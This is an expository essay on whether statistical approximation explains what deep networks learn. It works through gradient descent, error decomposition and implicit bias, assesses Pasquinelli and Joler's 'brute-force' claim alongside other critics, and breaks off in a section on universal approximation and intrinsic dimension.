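# Whether statistical approximation explains what deep networks learn

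## What a network learns and what would count as explaining it

Deep learning is the branch of machine learning that uses neural networks with many layers. A neural network is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers (its parameters, or weights), and training sets those numbers from examples. Engineers choose the form of the function, collect the examples and run the training. The trained network also gives outputs that nobody specified in advance, for inputs outside the examples. Researchers still disagree about why training produces these outputs and not others. Some writers in science and technology studies describe the whole process as brute-force statistical approximation. To judge that claim, we need an account of what training does, a few terms, and a rule for telling an explanation from a description.

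### How training works

A network receives its input, say a photograph, as a list of numbers. Each layer multiplies the numbers that reach it by weights, adds them up and passes the sums through a simple non-linear function, often one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The last layer produces the output. The lists of numbers that the earlier layers produce are the network's internal representations of the input. The representations of two photographs may be close together or far apart.

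Training also needs a measure of error, called the loss, which grows as the output moves away from the target value. The average loss over the training examples is the training error, and the average loss over new examples from the same source is the test error. A network generalises to the extent that it is accurate on examples it was not trained on.

Gradient descent lowers the training error, or loss, in small steps. Each step computes the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes as each parameter changes, and adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss: new parameters = old parameters − step size × gradient. Take a network with one parameter, f(x) = wx, and one example in which x = 2 and the target is 6. With squared error, the loss is (2w − 6)². At w = 1, the output is 2 and the loss is 16. The slope is 2 × (2 − 6) × 2 = −16, so the loss falls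 as w rises. With a step size of 0.05, w moves to 1 + 0.8 = 1.8, and the loss drops to 5.76. A second step gives w = 2.28 and a loss of about 2.07. Further steps bring w closer to 3, where the loss is zero. Training a large network uses the same arithmetic on billions of parameters at once, usually computing each step from a small random batch of examples (stochastic gradient descent).

Much of what a network learns from such training is associations. An association is a learned link between two items, or between an item and a property, where one raises the predicted score of the other. For example, a language model that gives "pepper" a higher probability after "salt" has learned to associate the two words.

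### Three sources of error

A trained network can fall short for different reasons, and Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, gave the split that theorists still use. Write E(f) for the expected loss of a function f on fresh examples. Let f\* be the best possible predictor, f_F the best one that the chosen family of functions contains, f_n the member of the family with the lowest training error, and f̃_n the function that the optimiser actually returns. Then, averaged over random training sets,

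E(f̃_n) − E(f\*) = [E(f_F) − E(f\*)] + [E(f_n) − E(f_F)] + [E(f̃_n) − E(f_n)].

The first bracket is the approximation error, which is large when the function class is too limited. A straight line cannot fit a parabola, for example, however much data there is. The second bracket is the estimation error, which comes from too small a sample. Vardi (2022), in *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*, illustrates it with noisy points from a degree-3 polynomial. A degree-8 polynomial fits those points more closely than a degree-3 one, but it overfits. The third bracket is the optimisation error, which arises when the optimiser stops too early, as it would if training ended at w = 2.28 in the example above.

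These errors trade off. A richer family lowers the approximation error but raises the estimation error. Rough optimisation reduces accuracy but leaves time to process more examples. Bottou and Bousquet compared four algorithms for linear models with a convex loss. They showed that the stochastic ones were the worst at minimising the training error but generalised best for a given computing time.

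Researchers still use this split, but the theory is least developed for the training algorithm. Jiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Analysis of Deep Learning*, point out that many analyses balance approximation against estimation and assume that the optimisation error is zero. The results in their review that control all three errors at once concern a special architecture of parallel subnetworks and a modified form of gradient descent.

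Bottou and Bousquet's original derivation also assumes, "for simplicity", that f_n is unique. Modern networks are usually overparameterised, meaning they have enough parameters to fit the training data in many different ways. There is then no single f_n, and the formula alone does not determine which of the many candidates training will reach. All three errors are also differences in loss, so two networks with the same expected loss have the same total error, however different they are inside.

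### When two curves fit the same points

The line y = x passes through the three training points (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2). So does the curve y = x + x(x − 1)(x − 2), because the extra term is zero at x = 0, 1 and 2. Both have zero training error, but at x = 3 the line gives 3 and the curve gives 9, and at x = 4 they give 4 and 28. Multiplying the extra term by any constant also gives a perfect fit.

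Suppose training has returned the line rather than the curve. Both minimise the training error, so that can't be the reason training returned the line. An account therefore explains a learned structure only if it gives a reason why that structure arose and not another that fits the training data equally well. Remarks about what a network *can* represent don't give such a reason on their own. This includes the theorem that a large enough network can approximate any continuous function, since it covers both the line and the curve.

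Every learning method needs something besides the examples to select what it learns. Gerbelot, Karagulyan and colleagues (2023) present the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows this, in *Applying statistical learning theory to deep learning*. For any learning rule that sees m examples out of |X| possible inputs in a two-way classification task, there is a source of data that a perfect predictor would classify without error but on which the rule's expected error is at least 1/2 − m/(2|X|). For example, ten black-or-white pixels give 1,024 possible inputs. A rule that has seen 100 examples can have an expected error of 0.45 or more, compared with 0.5 for tossing a coin, and the small improvement comes from memorising the examples.

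Inductive bias is whatever selects among the functions that fit the data. Gordon and desJardins quote Tom Mitchell's 1980 definition, which is any basis for choosing between generalisations "other than strict consistency with the instances". Such a bias can be an explicit term in the loss. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, uses a polynomial with a penalty that grows with the order of each coefficient, for example the sum of γʲwⱼ² with γ greater than 1. At γ = 2, the penalty is 2 for the line above and 62 for the curve, which expands to 3x − 3x² + x³. (The cubic through the three points with the smallest penalty is very slightly bent, but it is close to the line.) The penalty keeps the whole flexible family available but pushes the fit towards the simple member.

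Wilson's wider argument is that the surprising generalisation of deep networks occurs in simple linear models too, and that statistical theory has had the tools to describe it for decades. One of them is a bound that applies to every function on a list of candidates, even an infinitely long list, whatever the function's training error. An analyst assigns each candidate function h a prior weight P(h) before seeing the data. For a loss between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected error of h exceeds its training error on n examples by at most

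√[(log 1/P(h) + log 1/δ) / 2n].

Suppose that two functions fit 10,000 examples perfectly, and that their prior weights are 2⁻¹⁰ and 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. At 95% confidence, the bound on the error is about 2% for the first function and about 19% for the second. A statistical account that includes a preference among equal fits can therefore meet the standard. The bound can show that a network with a short description will generalise, but it holds for any prior and any optimiser, so it doesn't explain how training found such a network.

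### Bias that nobody wrote into the loss

Part of the inductive bias comes from the training procedure and does not appear in the loss. Researchers call this part the implicit bias, and a model with two parameters can show it. Suppose the model's output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and the only training example has x₁ = 1, x₂ = 2 and a target of 5. Every pair with w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 fits perfectly. Starting from zero, gradient descent ends at w₁ = 1, w₂ = 2, because the gradient always points along the direction (1, 2). Coordinate descent changes one parameter at a time, and if it starts from zero and always changes the one with the steepest slope, it ends at w₁ = 0, w₂ = 2.5. For a new input with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, the model outputs 1 if trained by gradient descent and 0 if trained by coordinate descent. Only gradient descent has produced an association between x₁ and the target, although both procedures used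 the same data and loss.

The arithmetic reflects a general result about linear regression, which Vardi explains. Gradient descent with very small steps converges to the perfect fit closest to its starting point. Gerbelot and colleagues add that coordinate descent tends instead towards solutions with a small sum of absolute weights, which usually means many weights are zero.

The evidence that something similar happens in real networks goes back at least to Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2014), in *In Search of the Real Inductive Bias*. They trained networks with one hidden layer of increasing width on handwritten digits and small photographs, without adding any penalty. On the digits, 32 hidden units were enough for a training error of zero. The test error kept falling as the layer grew beyond that, although it should have risen if the number of parameters were what limits overfitting. It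 still fell with size when they replaced 5% of the labels with random ones in a smaller version of the task. A different optimiser that used all the examples at every step gave almost the same curves, which is evidence against the randomness of the steps being the cause of the falling error.

Neyshabur and colleagues concluded that the optimisation was biased towards low-complexity solutions, perhaps ones with small weights. They also assumed that the vast majority of zero-error solutions would generalise badly. These experiments did not count such solutions, and the assumption can be wrong. If it is, the optimiser explains less of why the networks generalise.

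### Three kinds of learned structure

Learned structure is what training produces beyond a fit to the examples, and the term covers three things. The first is behaviour on new inputs, such as the value at x = 3 above. The second is internal organisation, meaning which items have similar representations and how strongly those representations reflect a given property. The third is the order of learning, since a network may separate animals from plants long before it separates robins from canaries.

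The distinction matters in practice because a reason to accept one kind of claim may not be a reason to accept another. Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained networks to compute several features of the same input. Even after the networks had learned all the features, their internal representations encoded some much more strongly than others, depending on how complex each feature was, how common it was in the data and when the network had learned it. Researchers could not have detected this imbalance from the networks' behaviour on the task.

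The order of learning seems to explain only part of the gap between easy and hard features. Networks tend to learn simple features first, but in a follow-up, *Representation biases*, Lampinen and colleagues (2025) report that training on the hard feature first narrows the gap without closing it. One further reason they suggest is that a non-linear feature can take several forms that are not equivalent, while the natural ways of representing a linear feature are all equivalent.

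*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) treats structured internal representations as one of the main facts that classical theory left unexplained. Wilson sees little special in how deep networks generalise, but lists representation learning among their relatively distinctive traits. Describing a network by how it fits data might therefore capture its behaviour well but its internal organisation poorly.

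### Four places the structure could come from

Simon and colleagues describe a training run by its architecture, data, task and learning rule, and stress that researchers can inspect and record all of them. To trace a structure to its origin, it is more useful to list the data, the architecture, the training procedure and human choices. Human choices overlap with the other three, since people pick those too, but they need a separate entry when a structure goes back to someone's decision about what counts as success, such as which labels to use, what the loss rewards or which of several trained networks to keep.

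Architecture and training procedure are also hard to separate. Gerbelot and colleagues rank the architecture as the largest contributor to implicit bias, because it determines how changing the parameters changes the function. They rank the geometry of the search second, and settings such as initialisation and step size last. They base this ranking on a few examples simple enough to analyse. Vardi reports a case that doesn't fit the ranking. In certain linear networks, when training stops at a fixed accuracy, the scale of the starting parameters determines which kind of solution the network reaches.

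The way to make progress is to change one source and hold the others fixed. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) does this for image networks. It compares 25 networks that have the same architecture and training images but were each trained for a different visual task. It also compares six networks trained on a smaller image collection with six trained on a larger one, matched by architecture family, and finds no effect of data scale on how universal their representations are. With only six networks in each group, the comparison could miss a fairly large effect. *SEMASIA* (2026) builds matched pairs of networks that differ in only one factor, such as the pretraining images or the random alteration of those images, and attributes any systematic difference in the geometry of their representations to that factor.

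One way to test how much the architecture contributes is to leave the network untrained. *How Architecture and Training Affect TPC Representations Across Experiments* (2026) does this with data from time projection chambers, detectors that record the tracks of charged particles. The researchers fitted a simple linear classifier to the representations of networks with random weights and of trained networks. In all 16 combinations of architecture and task, the random network's gain over a baseline that always guesses the most common class was larger than the further gain from training. The researchers credit the architecture with a large share of the useful structure. The architecture probably does contribute, but the baseline ignores the input, so part of the random network's gain may come from information that was already easy to read in the raw measurements.

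Holding the rest of a model fixed while changing one part is hard. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers removed some position-related terms from a language model and started both versions from the same random seed. The two versions shared 140 arrays of parameters, but 53 of these began with different values because building the smaller model used up the random numbers in a different order. The researchers wanted to estimate how much the removal changed the benefit of one way of presenting the data over another. Their first estimate of that interaction was −0.69. After they copied the shared parameters' starting values from one model to the other, the estimate was +0.07, with an interval that included zero. The smaller model still performed worse overall.

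## The claim that machine learning is brute-force approximation

*The Nooscope manifested* (Pasquinelli and Joler, 2020), an essay by a media philosopher and a new-media scholar, states the brute-force view plainly. It compares machine learning to a microscope or a telescope. The training data are the object under observation, the learning algorithm is the instrument, and the trained model is the image. Every lens distorts what it shows, and Pasquinelli and Joler set out to map the distortions that machine learning introduces.

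In their central passage, they write that the "intelligence" of machine learning comes from "algorithms of brute force approximation" and not from exact formulas. These algorithms, such as gradient descent, gradually build the function linking inputs to outputs through tiresome mechanical adjustment. They say neural networks are efficient because they can approximate the shape of any function, given enough layers and computing power. They call this gradual approximation the core feature of today's AI and add that "only from this perspective can one understand its potentialities and limitations".

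The essay is also a political manifesto. Pasquinelli and Joler want to "secularize" AI, that is, to treat it as an instrument of knowledge and not as an alien mind. They think talk of autonomous machines hides both the workers on whom the machines depend and the growing power of technology companies. This aim explains why they prefer a deflating description, but it has no bearing on whether the description is accurate. They also admit that no theory of learning explains why networks "work so well and how they fail so badly", and they compare this to the steam engine before thermodynamics.

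The passage and the essay around it make several claims, and some could be true while others are false.

| Claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Training adjusts a function in many small mechanical steps. | A training procedure that works in some other way |
| Networks are powerful because they can approximate any function. | Evidence that their success depends on something else |
| Only this perspective shows what AI can and cannot do. | A learned structure that another account predicts and this one does not |
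| Networks interpolate, compress and miss what is new. | Accurate outputs on inputs unlike the training examples |
| Data and human labour come first, and algorithms second. | Different structures learned from the same data, or learning without human records |

### Two senses of brute force

In computer science, brute force usually means trying every candidate until one works. A network with 100 weights, each limited to two values, has 2¹⁰⁰ possible settings, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. Trying them all at a billion per second would take about 40 trillion years.

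Gradient descent uses the slope to decide which way to move, instead of trying every setting as a brute-force search does. In the one-weight example of the previous section, f(x) = wx started at w = 1 and the best value was 3. A brute-force search over every value from −10 to 10, in steps of 0.01, needs 2,001 trials. Gradient descent comes within 0.01 of the answer in 11 steps, because each step removes 40% of the remaining distance. The gap widens as weights are added. A grid over two weights has about four million settings, and every further weight multiplies the number by 2,001. Gradient descent uses the backpropagation algorithm to compute the slopes for all the weights together, so the computation for one step grows only roughly in proportion to the number of weights. This works only if the weights can vary continuously, since a weight with only two values has no slope. Gradient descent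 may also miss the best setting because it follows the local slope, whereas exhaustive search is certain to find the best setting on its grid.

In *The New Associationism* (2026), the philosopher Daniel Rothschild draws a related contrast between hypothesis search and gradient descent. Some methods, such as the Bayesian models of cognitive science, search a space of hypotheses that someone has specified in advance and evaluate whole hypotheses against the evidence. Gradient descent scores the current parameters on individual examples and corrects them a little at a time, without anyone having to list the candidate hypotheses.

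An earlier version of the passage suggests that the strict sense was never intended. In *How a Machine Learns and Fails*, Pasquinelli (2019) offers a "grammar of error" for AI, a systematic list of its limits, biases and fallacies. He uses the phrase "brute-force gradual approximation" there too, but he calls the same adjustments "heuristic procedures". A heuristic is a guided shortcut, which is nearly the opposite of brute force in the strict sense. The 2020 version adds the carbon footprint of training as an example of a limit that the brute-force perspective reveals.

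"Brute force" is probably meant loosely here, as getting a result through a great deal of computation. In that sense the phrase is fair, since training a large network takes a lot of computation and energy. But the amount of computation doesn't determine which function the network learns. In the two-weight example of the previous section, gradient descent and coordinate descent both needed very little arithmetic, yet they learned different associations from the same data.

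The 2019 essay also misleadingly compares the small steps to small blocks used to fill an irregular area and estimate its size. Each block covers only one part of the area, but a step of gradient descent changes the weights, which can alter the function everywhere. In the one-weight example, each step tilts the whole line, so correcting the output at x = 2 also changes the output at x = 50. The comparison leaves out this effect, which is how training on some inputs produces outputs for others.

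### Minimisation, curve fitting and the word "only"

McQuillan writes in *manifesto on algorithmic humanitarianism* that machine learning does not really learn and is "simply mathematical minimisation". Pasquinelli and Joler quote this phrase with approval. McQuillan compares machine learning to fitting a straight line to a set of points at school. In openDemocracy, *towards anti fascist ai* compares it to least squares, which picks the line with the smallest sum of squared distances to the points.

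Whether machine learning deserves the word "learning" depends on the definition. Rothschild counts as learning any computational process that uses input data to improve performance, so fitting a line qualifies. The comparison with the school exercise has a more serious weakness. Minimising the squared distances identifies exactly one line, unless all the points share the same x. Training an overparameterised network also aims at minimisation, but that isn't enough to identify the network it produces.

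This may not matter much for McQuillan's purpose. He worries that aid organisations will use predictions to decide whom to help, and he wants people's councils to contest such decisions. He objects that the predictions rest on correlations and that nobody can easily question the reasoning behind them. Both objections would still apply even if we had a complete theory of how networks generalise.

Pasquinelli and Joler draw support from Judea Pearl, a pioneer of Bayesian networks, who believes that the field of machine learning is obsessed with "curve fitting", which records correlations without explaining them. A network could learn to predict rain from umbrellas, but the fitted curve would not show whether banning umbrellas would keep the streets dry. Pearl's complaint is about what one may conclude from a fit, and it leaves open why training reached one fit and not another. *How a Machine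 Learns and Fails* treats the leap from correlation to cause as a human fallacy, not a machine error.

The claim about power rests on the universal approximation theorem, which the 2019 essay mentions by name. The theorem proves that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. Rothschild accepts that this flexibility matters but thinks the architecture matters too. In a convolutional network, the kind long used for images, the same small set of weights processes every patch of the picture, so a network that learns to detect a feature in one corner can detect it in the others. Rothschild says that networks can feasibly learn visual recognition only with this kind of structure. That is probably too strong if it means convolution in particular, because transformers, an architecture first developed for language, also learn to recognise images. But they too apply the same weights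 to every patch. Such constraints reduce the range of functions a network can represent, so they would bring no benefit if the ability to approximate any function were the whole explanation.

The remaining claim is that "only" the perspective of approximation allows us to understand AI. This could mean that nobody understands a network without knowing that it is a function fitted to data, which is hard to deny and leaves room for further explanations of why the fit has the structure it has. It could also mean that this description is enough, but that would conflict with the essay's own comparison to the steam engine. An engineer in 1800 knew that steam pushes a piston, but it took thermodynamics to establish how much work an engine could get from a given amount of heat, which is a fact about the engine's potential and limits. Pasquinelli and Joler's account of approximation is like the engineer's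 description of the piston, and it still lacks a counterpart to thermodynamics.

### Interpolation, compression and the new

Pasquinelli and Joler distinguish interpolation, which predicts outputs for inputs within the range of the training data, from extrapolation, which goes beyond that range and often fails. This description is right, but knowing that a network interpolates doesn't tell us which value it will predict. At x = 1.5, well inside the range of the three training points in the previous section, the line gives 1.5 and the curve gives 1.125.

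The argument about compression has a similar problem. The essay's example is Inception v3, an image classifier from Google whose file takes up 92 megabytes. The 14 million labelled images of ImageNet, the source of its training images, occupy about 150 gigabytes. The authors take the ratio, about 1 to 1,600, as a partial measure of how much information the model distorts. The network can't reproduce the photographs, but its task was to predict their labels, which take much less space. Even with 20,000 categories, a label needs only about 14.3 bits, so 14 million of them fit into about 25 megabytes. The comparison of file sizes therefore doesn't show that a lack of space forced the network to generalise.

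The essay also repeats a textbook warning that a model which learns its training data too well will recognise only exact matches. Some networks overfit this way, but the digit networks of Neyshabur and colleagues are a counterexample to the general rule.

From interpolation and compression the authors infer a "logical limit", which they call the undetection of the new. A classifier, they say, cannot recognise a unique anomaly that appears for the first time, such as a new joke, a new metaphor or an unusual obstacle on the road. Whether they are right depends on what "new" means:

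- A new photograph of a cat is a new example of a familiar category. Networks handle such cases routinely.
- An object from a category outside the classifier's list is a harder case. A classifier that must choose among 1,000 labels will give the object one of the 1,000, however strange it is. But this follows from the decision to use a closed list, and a straight-line model with the same list would have the same defect.
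- A new metaphor changes the categories themselves. *How a Machine Learns and Fails* predicts that no statistical analysis of a million newspapers will ever produce Rimbaud's line "I is another".

The prediction about Rimbaud is hard to test today because the line is very likely in a large language model's training text. Blanket predictions about what networks will never do are also risky. Rothschild quotes a philosopher who wrote in 2002 that there were principled reasons why such models could not explain structured thinking, and notes that networks now beat people at chess and Go, solve Math Olympiad problems and write poetry. In the critics' favor, he notes that deep networks trained on observations of physical systems do not recover Newton's laws. Networks can fit the motions and still miss the short formula that generates them. This is a real limit, but it concerns which of several good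 fits training produces, and calling networks approximators is not enough to predict it.

### Data and labour as the first source

Pasquinelli and Joler write that "data are the first source of value and intelligence" and that algorithms are second. In the 2019 essay, training data were "probably" the most important factor in the quality of what a system learns. The 2020 essay drops the "probably". Neither essay reports an experiment that compares data with other factors.

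Their evidence is the history of particular datasets, especially ImageNet. Its makers downloaded millions of images from the web, took the categories from WordNet, a computational taxonomy of English words, and paid anonymous workers a few cents per task to label the images. According to the 2019 essay, the labelling took nine years. One of the categories for pictures of people was "failure, loser, nonstarter, unsuccessful person". No training procedure would have produced that label by itself, so an explanation of why a network applies it to a face has to include the taxonomy and the people who adopted it.

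The essay's best example of a learned association comes from DeepDream, a program that ran a network trained on ImageNet in reverse to generate images. When it generated dumbbells, a human arm was always attached. The training photographs presumably showed mostly dumbbells in use, which explains how the network could learn the association but doesn't fully explain why it relied on it. A network could fit the same data by identifying a dumbbell from the metal weight alone or from the weight and the arm together, and the labels don't favour either rule.

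The essay also moves between "value" and "structure", which are different things. Even if the architecture determined most of what a network learns from a set of photographs, a company would still profit from the work of the photographers and labellers. The economic claim could therefore be true even if the claim about the source of intelligence were false, and a critic of AI companies may care mainly about the economic claim.

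Taken literally, the labour claim is too broad. Pasquinelli and Joler write that the information source of machine learning is "always" a representation of human skills, activities and behaviours. Language models fit this well enough. As Rothschild points out, their targets come automatically from raw text, with no annotator, but people wrote the text. Game-playing systems fit it less well. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge*, a 2017 paper from the company DeepMind, describes a program that learned by playing against itself. People invented Go and designed the program, but the games it learned from didn't record anyone's skill.

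Pasquinelli also connects AI to the history of labour in a book, *The Eye of the Master* (2023). The 2020 essay cites the book, then still forthcoming, for the view that algorithms have since ancient times been economic procedures, designed to reach a result with the least time, energy and work. The essay also locates the origin of machine intelligence in the division of labour. This explains why people built such machines and for what purpose, but it isn't meant to explain why gradient descent settles on one set of weights rather than another.

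Andrews (2025), in *The Immortal Science of ML*, argues that machine learning can't work from data alone. Andrews treats machine learning as a form of induction because it extrapolates from a limited number of observations to new cases. Since Hume, philosophers have held that induction needs background assumptions, and the no-free-lunch theorems give a formal version of the same point for learning algorithms. Andrews concludes that machine learning needs assumptions too, and that they enter when people formulate the problem, collect the data, design the model, train it and judge the results. Andrews is arguing against scientists, journalists and philosophers who expect machine learning to make theory unnecessary, not against the Nooscope. Pasquinelli and Joler agree with Andrews that raw data don't exist.

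The practical side of the argument is based on two cases. AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the three-dimensional shape of proteins, received alignments of related protein sequences as input. These are informative because parts of a protein that vary together across species may touch in the folded molecule. Its designers also built bond chemistry into the loss function. The other case is a popular method for mapping gene activity, which reduces data with a vast number of dimensions to two. Its supporters praise it for letting researchers explore data without prior hypotheses. When the computational biologists Tara Chari and Lior Pachter tried the method on a known shape, the resulting picture hid the original structure and showed groupings that were not in it.

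The false groupings in the gene-activity case came from the method and not from the data, so the case bears directly on where structure comes from. The AlphaFold case is weaker evidence. Andrews credits AlphaFold's success to the theory that went into it, but the system also had a very large database, and the example doesn't separate the two contributions. The word "theory" is also used broadly here. An inductive bias is an assumption in the sense of the no-free-lunch theorems, but it need not be a theory that anybody holds. The implicit bias of gradient descent, for example, takes effect whether or not any engineer knows about it.

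### Statistical modelling as an old objection

Defenders of symbolic rules were the first to describe neural networks as mere statistics, and they did so before deep learning. In 1988, the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn attacked connectionism, the research programme that modelled the mind with neural networks. They wrote that connectionism treats learning as "basically a sort of statistical modeling". They proposed instead that some learning is theory construction, in which the learner frames hypotheses and tests them against evidence. They argued that a system sensitive only to frequencies would not acquire the systematic rules that much of human thought requires.

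Rothschild agrees that deep learning works by statistical modelling, but he rejects the conclusion drawn from this, since he thinks statistical modelling has turned out to be very powerful. He leaves room for debate about how systematic the networks are. He attributes most of the major successes to one kind of learning. A language model predicts a missing word, and the text supplies the answer. An image generator learns to predict the noise added to a picture. A chess program learns to predict how promising a position is, using its own later estimates as targets. In each case, every prediction has a target, so gradient descent can train the network.

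He takes this as support for a modest associationism. Associationism is the view that minds learn by forming links in response to experience, as when Pavlov's dog came to expect food at the sound of a bell. Two of its traditional ideas do well, on his account. One is that a single learning rule works across very different domains, and the other is that learning consists of small corrections of error. The link to psychology is close. Robert Rescorla, who helped to formulate a leading theory of conditioning, observed that it is virtually identical to a rule for training simple networks. In that rule,

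change in a cue's strength = learning rate × (outcome − total strength of all cues present).

An error-correcting rule does more than count how often things occur together. Suppose a dog hears a bell before food until the bell's associative strength reaches 1, the value assigned to the food. A bell and a light then come together before food. Because the bell already predicts the food, the error is zero and the light gains no strength. If the order is reversed, the bell and the light come together first and gain a strength of 0.5 each. When the bell then comes alone before food, its strength rises to 1, and the light keeps its 0.5. The light has preceded food equally often in both cases, but because of the order of training, the dog associates the light with food only in the second. Anyone who objects to "frequency-sensitive" learning therefore needs to specify which rule they mean, because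 an error-correcting rule and a simple tally can give different results even in a case this small.

Rothschild also identifies limits to associationism. Convolutional networks and transformers have structures that no classical associationist envisaged, and the learning rule is only one component of such systems. He distinguishes training, which consists of slow corrections, from use, when the trained network may work through a problem step by step in a way that looks more like reasoning than conditioning. A correct account of training therefore does not by itself explain what the trained network does.

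He is concerned with human learning, and the lessons he draws depend on AI systems being good models of human learners. His evidence for a single learning rule also bears on the brute-force claim. If much the same rule produces image classifiers, language models and chess programs, the rule alone can't explain why their internal structures differ, so the differences must come from the data, the targets or the architecture.

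### Replies from the humanities

Critics of AI have also begun to question each other's methods. In *The Method of Critical AI Studies, A Propaedeutic*, Offert and Dhaliwal (2024) object to the habit of refuting a probabilistic system with a single bad output. Their example is image generators that drew hands with too many fingers. Newer models no longer have this fault, so the critiques that relied on it are now much weaker. They also object to treating models as black boxes. They argue that a critic who looks only at inputs and outputs ends up with folk theories, which seem to work but have no connection to the technical reality.

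Offert and Dhaliwal don't apply that label to the brute-force claim, and it wouldn't quite fit, because Pasquinelli and Joler name the algorithm, describe its steps and themselves reject the rhetoric of the black box. The two groups are not far apart, since the Nooscope essay quotes Offert and thanks him for comments. But Offert and Dhaliwal point out that AI models are historical objects, which build on earlier architectures and often contain parts of earlier models or even whole ones. The brute-force description tends to hide this history, so it may leave out much of what shapes a new network, including decisions that engineers made years before its training began.

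In *Language Machines*, Leif Weatherby, a scholar of German literature and digital culture, asks readers to see language as "an internally structured web of signs" rather than assume that it exists primarily to refer to things. The idea goes back to the linguist Ferdinand de Saussure, who held that a word gets its value from its differences from other words. Manley, introducing an interview with Weatherby, summarises the book as arguing that large language models have separated cognition from language and computation in a way that matches earlier structuralist theories. One reviewer, deontologistics, in *Computation and its Connotations*, had a similar reaction to word2vec, a method that turns each word into a list of numbers based on the words that appear near it in texts. He thought it was the clearest vindication of Saussure that anyone had produced.

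If Weatherby is right, approximation is only one way to understand these systems. A language model approximates something that already has a structure, which linguists described long before anyone trained a network. This account still places the source of what the model learns in the data, as Pasquinelli and Joler do, but in a system of relations between words rather than in separate correlations. It is also testable, since a network trained on text with those relations destroyed should fail to learn the same structure. It doesn't explain how training finds that structure when many other fits to the data are possible.

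A few writers have tried to combine the technical and the social study of machine learning. According to Malik's *A Hierarchy of Limitations in Machine Learning* (2020), Adrian Mackenzie's *Machine Learners* (2017) treats different disciplines' knowledge of the same models together and relates practitioners' own understanding to its social setting. Malik chooses a more practical method, and agrees with the 2019 essay that technical and social limits should be studied together. The Nooscope essay cites Malik in return.

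Malik's conclusions are narrower, however. He attributes many of the limits to people using machine learning alone, rather than to the method itself. His technical argument also corrects the claim in *How a Machine Learns and Fails* that there is no scientific method for evaluating a trained model. Researchers can evaluate a model by estimating its test error, and Malik examines when a common way of doing this goes wrong. If the examples depend on one another, as repeated records of the same person do, the test can make the model look more accurate than it will be on new people.

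No learning theorist seems to have answered the brute-force passage in print, and the critics do not seem to have responded in print to any result from learning theory. Some researchers would accept part of the critics' description. The computer scientist Ben Recht writes that his field improves its models by "blindly optimizing without understanding", though he is describing how engineers work, not what the networks learn. Learning theorists ran most of the experiments that bear on the brute-force claim for their own reasons, not to reply to the critics.

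## What approximation theory guarantees and what it leaves open

Pasquinelli and Joler attribute the efficiency of neural networks to their ability to approximate any function. Approximation theory is the branch of mathematics that studies how closely one family of functions can match a target and how large the matching function has to be. One of its theorems proves that neural networks have this ability under certain conditions, but the theorem is not enough to support their explanation.

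### The universal approximation theorem

George Cybenko (1989) and Kurt Hornik (1991) proved the classical versions. They concern a network with one hidden layer of m units:

f(x) = a₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + … + aₘσ(wₘ·x + bₘ).

Here σ is the activation function, the non-linear step in each unit, and a₁ to aₘ are the output weights. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) gives a general form of the theorem. If σ is continuous and not a polynomial, the target g is continuous, and the inputs come from a closed and bounded region, then for any tolerance ε > 0, some choice of m and weights keeps the network within ε of g everywhere in the region.

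The function σ can't be a polynomial. If it were a cubic, the output would be a polynomial of degree at most three, however many units the network had. The region has to be bounded because some networks can only approximate certain functions over a limited range. For example, a network of ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero, computes a function with finitely many straight pieces, and the last piece can't stay close to x² as x grows. The number m depends on the target and the tolerance, so no single size of network works for every continuous function.

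The idea behind the proof is easy to see with one input. Suppose the target is x² between 0 and 1 and the tolerance is 0.1. The slope never exceeds 2, so x² rises by at most 0.1 over any stretch of length 0.05. Take hidden units that output 0 up to some point and 1 from there on. Place one at each of 0.05, 0.10 and so on up to 0.95, and give each an output weight equal to the rise in x² since the previous point. As x increases, the units switch on one after another, and their sum climbs like a staircase that stays within 0.1 of the curve. Nineteen units are enough. (These units jump, but a steep smooth σ gives nearly the same staircase.)

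Every weight in this construction comes from the target itself, so building the staircase requires knowing x² at all the grid points, whereas training uses only examples. The theorem therefore leaves open whether gradient descent would find suitable weights, how many examples it would need, and which function it would produce when many fit the examples equally well.

Polynomials are universal approximators too. By the Stone–Weierstrass theorem, a polynomial of high enough degree can come as close as we like to any continuous function on a closed and bounded region. If universality explained why networks recognise photographs well, high-degree polynomials should do it equally well. Universality also doesn't separate one kind of network from another. Zhao reports newer theorems showing that ReLU networks can be universal when they are narrow but arbitrarily deep. A width of about one more than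 the number of inputs can be enough, at least when the error is averaged over the region. Zhao treats universality as a sanity check, which rules out the possibility that the architecture is incapable of the task.

### The curse of dimensionality

With more than one input, the staircase becomes a lookup table. We cut the region into small boxes and store one value of the target for each. Dividing each axis into ten intervals gives 10 boxes for one input, 100 for two and 10ᵈ for d inputs. This exponential growth is called the curse of dimensionality.

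A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, three for each pixel. If each number could take ten values, there would be 10³⁰⁷² possible images, and a lookup table would need an example for each. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of photographs of this size in ten categories, has 50,000 training images. A cleverer method would not help if we knew only that the target was continuous. Zhao explains that a continuous function can vary independently in many small regions, so any method that controls the error everywhere has to inspect all of them. Networks classify these photographs well, so the task must have more structure than continuity.

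Part of that structure may lie in the images. Most settings of the 3,072 numbers look like static, and real photographs may occupy a thin, curved surface inside the full space. The intrinsic dimension of a collection is the number of variables needed to locate a point on that surface. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (Pope, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) estimates it from the distances between each image and its k nearest neighbours. The method uses the fact that doubling the radius around a point doubles the number of neighbours on a line, quadruples it on a flat sheet and multiplies it by 2ᵈ in d dimensions. The estimates rise with k at first, so the table gives a range for each of three collections from the paper, along with the number of points in a grid with ten per axis.

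| Collection | Numbers per image | Estimated intrinsic dimension | Grid points |
|---|---|---|---|
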